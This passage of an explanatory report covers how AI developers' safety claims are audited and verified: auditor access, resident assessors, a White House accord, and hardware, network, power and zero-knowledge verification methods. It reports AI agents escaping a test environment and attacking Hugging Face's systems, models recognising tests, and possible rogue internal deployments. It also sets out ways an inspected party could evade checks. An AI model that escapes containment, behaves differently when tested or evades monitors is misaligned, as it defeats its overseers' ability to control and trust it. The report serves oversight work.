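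The main reason to use an auditor, rather than require developers to publish more, is confidentiality. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. An auditor can read such material, keep it secret and publish a conclusion. Outsiders then rely on the auditor's word instead of the developer's, which is an improvement only if the auditor has less reason to mislead them and has seen enough to support the conclusion.

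### An audit step by step

To check the test rule, including for models used only internally, an auditor first needs a precise standard, such as a requirement that the version in use scored below a stated limit on a named test before its first use. A promise of "adequate testing" is too vague to audit. Few current safety claims are precise enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, and that outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing evidence that could later be used to develop standards.

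The next step is to set the audit's scope by specifying which models, months, offices and data centers it covers. An audit that covers only released models can accurately report no violations even if the developer is running an untested model internally. The parties then agree on access, meaning what the auditor may read, run, copy and ask.

Once access is settled, the auditor picks models at random from the developer's list and looks for the test result for each. The sampling formula given earlier determines how many to pick. Because the list may be incomplete, the auditor also picks random hours from the computers' job records, checks which model was running, and looks for it on the list. This second search finds missing models only if they ran on computers the auditor knows about.

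The auditor then writes up the findings, and the developer usually gets a chance to correct factual mistakes. To report honestly, the auditor needs three possible verdicts: the developer complied, it broke the rule, or the auditor couldn't tell. Without the third, auditors with poor access tend to certify that the developer complied. Finally, someone other than the developer's managers has to see the result. The right to publish matters because regulators and rivals can't act on findings they never learn about.

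### What each level of access can expose

| Auditor's access | False claims it can expose | How a cheat could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A conclusion that the cited evidence doesn't support | Leave out the failed tests |
| Queries to the model | "The model refuses dangerous requests" | Give the auditor a safer version, or one that recognizes tests |
| Weights and internals | "The model lacks this ability", or "this is the version we tested" | Show the auditor one model and run another |
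| Staff and internal systems | "We ran the test once", or "no other model is in use" | Move the work to systems the auditor doesn't know about |

Outside auditors can find weaknesses in a company's argument just by reading it carefully. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a staff survey too small and coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

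In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send questions to a model and read its answers. A single dangerous answer disproves a claim that the model never gives them, but even many harmless answers don't prove it, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. An auditor can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal activity, or retrain it slightly to see whether an ability it appeared to lack was merely suppressed. The auditor can also check whether the tested model's files match those of the model in service.

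Casper and colleagues also argued for what they called outside-the-box access, which covers material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. In response to worries about leaks, they pointed to secure premises, interfaces that let auditors run an analysis without taking the weights away, and the legal duties that bind auditors in other industries.

Complete access to a finished model doesn't show auditors how the company operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this matters. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers,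 cites an incident from July 2026. Well before there was a final version to test, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Auditors need access to a company's staff and internal systems to answer questions about the company itself. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without permission, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. METR couldn't have learned this by questioning a public chatbot.

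### Assurance levels

Two companies can both say they "passed an independent audit" when one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent a year inside the building. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, was published by AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At each higher level, they get more access and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

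The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper levels still need technical work, which matters here because the lower levels do not fully cover a party that may be hiding something. A first-level audit of the test rule would catch a disorganized developer and probably a careless cheat. To rule out a well-prepared cheat, the auditor needs evidence that the developer didn't select, and much of that has to come from the computers themselves.

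### Resident assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A resident assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The idea comes from banking, where regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks.

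Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work, on terms described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

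OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements that differ from one assessor to the next. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names four:

- Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. METR's earlier tests at OpenAI had found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.
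- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models.
- Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. They are useful to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

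| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its first study there; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Close to that of in-house risk staff | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
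| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Control over publication | No veto | Advance sight of the report; no published results on models used only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce has access to at least one internal-only model, so its staff could discover that OpenAI was breaking the test rule by using that model without a proper test. The board committee would learn of this, but the ban on publishing results about internal models would prevent Transluce from telling the public or rival companies.

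According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

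### The White House accord

Outside auditing also has the backing of the US government, though not yet the force of law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments, each of which partly checks the one before:

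1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

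The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes the text as allowing the steps to become law "over time", and notes that the companies were already taking some of them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes. In the inspection game described earlier, the detection rate needed to deter cheating approaches 100% as the loss from being caught approaches zero. Any deterrence must therefore come from customers, investors, employees and the chance of harsher legislation.

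The September text had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced a set of dates agreed with the companies, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to have formed its internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit. The sequence is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The company also writes those standards itself.

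### Laws and bills on audits

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. In September 2026 the state became the first to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International. Such standards could help with the problem Cotra raises, because two auditors who apply the same standard should reach comparable verdicts.

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it and had passed none of them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases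 an advanced model, so evidence about the model would be needed before release.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the banking model. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and a developer could not dismiss them for being inconvenient, as it can an assessor it has invited in. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

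### The auditor the company chose

Critics say the voluntary arrangements aren't independent enough to justify the comparison with banking. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

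A company that can choose its auditor can influence the result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 70% chance of detecting a certain violation. A company that hires one of them has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can secretly hire all three and publish only the most favorable report, its chance rises to 66%. Requiring companies to announce each audit before it begins would remove most of this advantage, just as registering test runs in advance exposes the failed ones.

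Evaluators mainly respond to concerns about conflicts of interest by refusing payment. METR and Transluce took no fees for the work described above, and Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid assessor still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access. Goodfire has had a different kind of tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. A later section covers experiments on whether such pressures change what auditors write.

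Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomes outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. That would address the problem that companies can revoke auditors' access, and it would reduce the pressure on auditors to please them. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, which has no obvious reason to trust an American agency's auditors more than an American company's.

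### Narrow scope and missing evidence

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. This rule discourages the people who would know about a skipped test from coming forward. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce doesn't claim to have employee-like access and calls its pilot a first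 step.

A company with something to hide could also wait out a short visit. Transluce's pilot, for example, lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI knows when it ends. Similarly, a party to a treaty can cheat safely once the inspector has used up the last visit. One of the better arguments for permanent residence is that it leaves no end date to wait for.

Redactions can greatly limit what an audit proves to anyone but the auditor, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. For this study, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic removed most of the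 evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted the evidence, and list in general terms what was missing.

Members of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. The committee has a conclusion about a company from an expert the company selected, and it can't examine the reasons for that conclusion. METR has said that much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation, so a second reader might well have disagreed even if no one had lied.

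Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would then still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. It would also be easier to tell competent evaluators from lenient ones, and other companies could copy safety practices that worked. Where secrecy is necessary, letting a second auditor or a parliamentary committee read the full report in confidence would be a reasonable compromise.

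### Too few auditors

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work to study one question at one company. Checking every model, test and data center against a rule would take far more work, and the people who can do it are also the ones AI companies most want to hire. METR already serves both Anthropic and OpenAI, and under the accord six companies are supposed to have an external auditor by the end of December.

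Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and argue for expanding the profession quickly without lowering its standards. Large consulting firms could supply staff, as Accenture has begun to do at Anthropic, but auditing accounts doesn't teach anyone how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. AI can do some of the reading. METR used the free access Anthropic gave it mostly for data analysis. An auditor who relies on the inspected company's models for this would need to check a sample of the output by hand.

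## The case for measuring the computers directly

An auditor who picks random hours from a developer's job records still depends on the software that wrote those records, and the developer controls that software. Supporters of technical verification would rather check claims against traces that are harder for the developer to manipulate. Running a model draws electric current, moves data between machines and produces numbers that anyone with the same model and inputs can recompute. If a developer claims that its chips ran a tested model for customers all night, the power use, data traffic and computed numbers should all be consistent with that claim.

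Measurement could also ease the shortage of auditors. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a full system would screen millions of jobs a day, far more than any team of people could. But the measuring equipment has to work inside a building owned by the party being inspected.

### From a research agenda to a request for tools

The idea is about six years old. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how developers could make claims that others can check. They called for security features in AI chips and better measurement of how much compute a project uses. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, dates the start of the field to that paper in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

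*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned the idea into a design for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Developers would record each run in enough detail for an inspector to confirm that it had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

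On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies publicly asked for such tools in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day, when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that competition would keep any one company from slowing down. The statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

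Some of the work has already begun. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on chip security, recomputation, analog sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. They expect that a determined state could get around all three until much more research and attack testing has been done. A fourth approach, zero-knowledge proofs, relies on mathematics instead of special equipment.

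### Attestation by the chip

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what software it runs. The chip contains a secret key, installed by its manufacturer, that nobody should be able to read out. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The verifier then sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that the inspected party can't replay an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine keys and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

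This shows that a genuine chip has loaded approved software. If that software also records a hash of each model it loads, the verifier can compare the record with the hash of the model that passed the required test. Baker and colleagues think chips could eventually log their activities this way for confidential analysis, and that this layer might leave the smallest margin of error. However, they list several unsolved problems, including how to tell which model a program is running when the program's author has tried to disguise the model.

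Companies already use attestation to protect their own secrets. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a 2025 sketch by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs in which a server receives decryption keys only if its startup measurements match the expected values. In such a system, the party relying on the attestation chose the hardware and controls the building.

Under an AI agreement, the party that relies on the attestation usually controls neither the chip nor its vendor. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust from the AI company to the chip vendor's master keys, firmware and success in preventing leaks from the chip. Nvidia's description of security on its H100 chip, as noze quotes it, excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about remote hackers, but it matters more when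 the suspect owns the chip, can keep it in a laboratory for years and may have a government's help.

Attestation is therefore more useful to a domestic regulator than to a rival state. An American agency might accept Nvidia's keys as evidence about an American developer, even though Nvidia sells that developer its chips, but the Chinese government has little reason to. The low-trust draft treats every chip as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it made it domestically, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden alterations. Attestation costs little on chips that already support it, but chips that are too insecure have to be replaced, and new AI hardware takes years to develop and deliver.

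### Network taps and recomputation

A second approach requires no trust in the AI chips. Large models run on many chips that exchange data over cables, and a model's answers also leave the machines over cables. A network tap is a small device that copies the traffic on a cable. The low-trust draft proposes fitting taps to existing data centers, recording all the traffic, and later rechecking a random sample.

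For example, suppose a rule forbids using a model before it passes a given test, and the verifier has already registered a hash of every model that passed. A customer asks a chatbot about a tax form and gets a reply of 300 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

1. **Capture.** The fiber cable carrying the question and the reply is split, and a tap receives a copy of the signal. The tap cuts the data into pieces and computes a signed hash of each. It is a fixed circuit that nobody can reprogram. Several taps from different suppliers do the same work, so that the parties can compare their results.
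2. **Commitment.** The verifier receives the hashes, which reveal nothing about the tax question. The developer stores the data itself.
3. **Labeling.** The developer states which hashes belong to this request, which model answered it and which random numbers the model used.
4. **Challenge.** Days later, the verifier picks this request at random.
5. **Opening.** The developer copies the stored data into a sealed room of computers on its own premises, with no connection to the outside. Those computers hash the data again. If the new hashes match the old ones, this is the data that went through the cable on Tuesday.
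6. **Recomputation.** The sealed computers load the model named on the label, confirm that its hash is on the register, give it the customer's question and check whether it produces the same reply.
7. **Verdict.** The room releases a result in a format agreed in advance, such as "match" or "no match", and the operators wipe the memory. A mismatch starts the sequence of inquiries that the parties agreed on.

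The developer can write anything on the label in step 3, but a false label should lead to a mismatch in step 6. If an untested model produced the reply and the label names a tested one, the tested model will not reproduce the reply. If the label names the untested model, the register shows the violation.

The verifier fears that the sealed room will produce a forged verdict, and the developer fears that its model will leak. The draft proposes separating the powerful computers that rerun the model from a few simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what leaves the room. Each side can build its own versions of these devices, and the two sides cross-check the results. Data moves in and out through components simple enough for both sides to inspect, and confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. A later section covers a similar problem faced by nuclear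 inspectors, who have had to confirm a fact about a weapon without learning its design.

This system still needs people and physical security, because otherwise the inspected party could tamper with the taps. The draft assumes that guards and cameras watch who enters the data center and what they touch, sensors check for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors examine a random selection of the equipment. The developer may ask for inspection teams with varied backgrounds, so that members watch one another.

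The recomputation takes little computing because it covers only a sample. Suppose a service answers 10 million similar requests a day and the verifier rechecks 3,000. This adds about 0.03% to the total computing, and by the sampling formula given earlier, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching an untested model that wrote one reply in a thousand. The sealed rooms, taps and guards probably cost more than the computing. The draft sets a target cost of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, with installation in weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the whole system to test these design goals.

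A tap records only the traffic on its own cable. To show that the chips did nothing else, the verifier also has to account for their working time, as in the earlier example of the country with 100,000 chips. Neither taps nor recomputation can detect a data center the verifier doesn't know about. Finding one is mainly a job for inspectors and intelligence agencies.

### Why the same job gives slightly different numbers

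A complication for Step 6 is that a computer that runs the same model twice on the same question often gets slightly different numbers, even when nobody has cheated. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens even if the software always picks the most likely next token or users run the model on their own hardware.

The cause is rounding. AI chips store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Running a language model involves a huge number of these additions, and their order depends on the software and on how the server groups requests, so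 a busy server may get different results from a quiet one. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that a single changed token alters every later token, because the model reads its own earlier output.

A developer can remove the differences by making its software perform every addition in a fixed order, which usually makes it somewhat slower. The DiFR ("divergence from reference") method allows for the differences instead. It rechecks a reply using the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates a sequence of seemingly random numbers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software uses the next number in the sequence to choose a token.

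Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 62% and "payment" 38%, and the software chooses "refund" whenever the random number is below 0.62. The number is 0.35, so it chooses "refund". During the recheck, rounding changes the probability to 61.98%, but the same random number still selects "refund". The choice would change only if the number fell between 0.6198 and 0.62, a 1 in 5,000 chance. Without a known seed, the verifier would have had to accept either word and would have learned much less.

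The recheck also feeds the model the original reply up to each point, so one flipped token doesn't spoil the comparison for later tokens. DiFR then scores how far the reply departs from what the reference copy of the model would have chosen. A token that nearly tied with the reference copy's choice adds little to the score, while one that the reference copy would almost never have chosen adds a lot. The verifier flags the reply if the total is higher than rounding can explain.

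Solberg's work suggests that cheating can change far more tokens than rounding does. An integer version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B, which uses less precise arithmetic, had a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. That rate would produce about 41 differences in a 300-token reply. If honest rounding changed one token in 200, a figure chosen for illustration, an honest recheck would find one or two. With a limit of 15 differences, a verifier would almost never confuse the two cases. If a developer had only lightly retrained its model after the test, there would be fewer differences, so the verifier would need more text or would also have to compare numbers from inside the model.

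Song, who designs proofs for customers of commercial AI services, rejects DiFR for that purpose because checking requires the model's weights, the full text and the seed, none of which an ordinary customer has. This objection doesn't apply to the sealed room, because the computers in it have all three and the verifier receives only the verdict.

### Current, power and other analog signals

Training and inference make different demands on a chip's memory and processors, so they produce different patterns of electricity use. An analog sensor can measure these patterns from outside the chip, without relying on the chip's own reports. Baker and colleagues propose using sensors to estimate the total work a data center did, then checking whether the declared jobs add up to that total. This requires predicting how much power each declared job should use, which they list as an open research problem.

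The most detailed recent test is in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current while the chip was idle, training or running inference, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the changing current in it. The rule in the experiment allowed idling and inference but prohibited training.

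Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of the permitted work alone, and the model flagged any current that didn't resemble them. A verifier using this method doesn't have to predict how a determined cheat would disguise its work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

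These results are very good, but the experiment was small. With no misses in 188 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, and higher if a real cheat thought of something that Kimpson didn't. A working data center also runs a much greater variety of jobs. The monitor distinguishes training from other work but doesn't distinguish one model from another, so it would support a limit on training much better than a rule against using untested models. People disagree about whether it would be enough to check only that chips do inference, which this report covers later.

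The greatest weakness is the reference recording, which depends on the operator's declaration of what the chip was doing. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording causes an obvious failure: when idle periods were left out, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of declared idling. A corrupt recording is more dangerous because the failure can go unnoticed. If the recording includes prohibited training, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and can miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work.

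The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of what the chip did during the recording. An inspector could supervise the recording, or the verifier could recompute a sample of the jobs run during that time. New kinds of permitted work would probably require new recordings, because the monitor flags unfamiliar work as suspicious. Each new recording would need to be verified in the same way.

### From one false alarm to 11,000 an hour

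One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable on a single chip, but a verifier monitoring 100,000 chips separately at that rate would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8). This estimate is based on only one false alarm, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour.

A real violation could get lost among the false alarms. Suppose the developer secretly trains a model on 1,000 of the chips and each raises one alarm in the first hour. About 92% of that hour's alarms would be false, even though the monitor had flagged every chip involved. If people had to investigate every alarm, they would soon start ignoring them.

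The verifier can do much better by combining alarms. A large training run occupies many connected chips at once, whereas random errors should affect one chip at a time. Suppose each server holds eight chips, each false alarm lasts less than a minute, and false alarms on different chips are independent. A given chip then raises a false alarm in about one minute out of 528. There are 70 ways to choose four chips out of eight, so the chance that at least four raise one in the same minute is approximately

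70 × (1 ÷ 528)⁴ ≈ 0.0000000009

With 12,500 servers, the verifier would see such a false alarm about once every two months.

That figure is too optimistic, because the eight chips share a power supply and usually work on the same job, so an unusual but permitted job could trigger alarms on all of them at once. A second, different check would resolve most of these cases. The verifier uses the alarm to identify which server and which minutes to examine, then asks for the committed network records from that time and has them recomputed in the sealed room. People would have to step in only if the recomputation also failed.

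### Zero-knowledge proofs

The fourth mechanism, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no sealed room or guards. It proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement would be that a particular model, fixed in advance by a cryptographic commitment, produced a particular reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the model.

It may seem strange that a short proof can establish the result of billions of calculations. Many of these systems rely on a property of polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. If two different polynomials have a highest power of *d*, they can agree for at most *d* values of *x*. In simplified form, a proof works as follows. The developer writes out every step of the calculation as a long list of numbers, encodes the list as a polynomial and commits to it. The rules of arithmetic then become equations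 between polynomials. The verifier tests those equations at a random point that the developer couldn't predict. If any step was wrong, the two sides of an equation are different polynomials, and

chance that a false calculation passes ≤ *d* ÷ number of possible points

If *d* is one million and there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, roughly the number Solberg's system uses for most of its random tests, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10³¹. The developer protects the model by mixing random numbers into the calculation so that the values it reveals carry no information about the weights.

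Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes a lot of computation, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) predicts that making this more efficient will take specialized hardware as well as better mathematics. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that works on a model of realistic size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The uses listed in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) include letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference and that companies serve only approved models.

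The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports the measurements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length, is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Other accounts round this to between 70 and 95 times.

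If proving an answer takes 72 times as much computation as producing it, a company that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers would need another 72,000 to prove every answer. Sampling reduces the extra computation to about 0.7% if the company commits to all its answers and the verifier asks for a proof of one in 10,000. Under the low-trust draft, zero-knowledge proofs would therefore replace the sealed room only if they mature, and taps and random samples would still be used.

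Solberg, whose Sable system competes with FlashProve, notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely to follow the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. Sable covers whole replies and their random choices, but proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own software. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit models that are already public.

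Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because floating-point rounding would make an exact proof impossible. A company must either serve that version to its customers or prove something slightly different from what it ran. Song objects that an honest company would then sometimes be unable to prove a reply, and proposes proving random samples of the original floating-point calculation, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. Under Song's default settings, the system is guaranteed to catch a company only if at least half of the computation, measured by the work it takes, or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% makes a proof 6.6 times as expensive.

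The verifier no longer has to trust the developer, the chipmaker or a guard, but it does have to trust software. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, the formally checked version of its protocol and its running code match exactly. The project includes a second, slower proof checker with machine-checked guarantees, which has agreed with the fast one on every test so far. The program that produces the proofs has no such guarantees. This matters less to the verifier, because a correct checker should reject bad proofs whatever produced them. The developer is more exposed, because a bug in that program could leak its model's weights.

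A proof also doesn't show when or where a calculation ran. Song writes that the proof in a similar system establishes possession of a valid calculation, not "which GPU executed what". A developer could honestly prove every public reply while running an untested model for its own researchers on other chips. To rule that out, the verifier has to tie the proofs to particular machines and account for what those machines do the rest of the time, which again requires taps or sensors.

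Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources such proofs would need for models of up to 13 billion parameters by measuring individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results. This is useful engineering, but far from proving a complete training run of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How the four mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What it can show | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Cost | Maturity in December 2026 |
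|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip runs approved software | The chipmaker and its supply chain | Low on suitable chips, high if others need replacing | On sale for protecting data, but weak against an owner with physical access |
| Taps and recomputation | The declared model wrote this reply | Its own simple devices, and the guards and inspectors on site | Target of under 10% of the hardware price, ideally under 1% | Components and a pilot on one rack |
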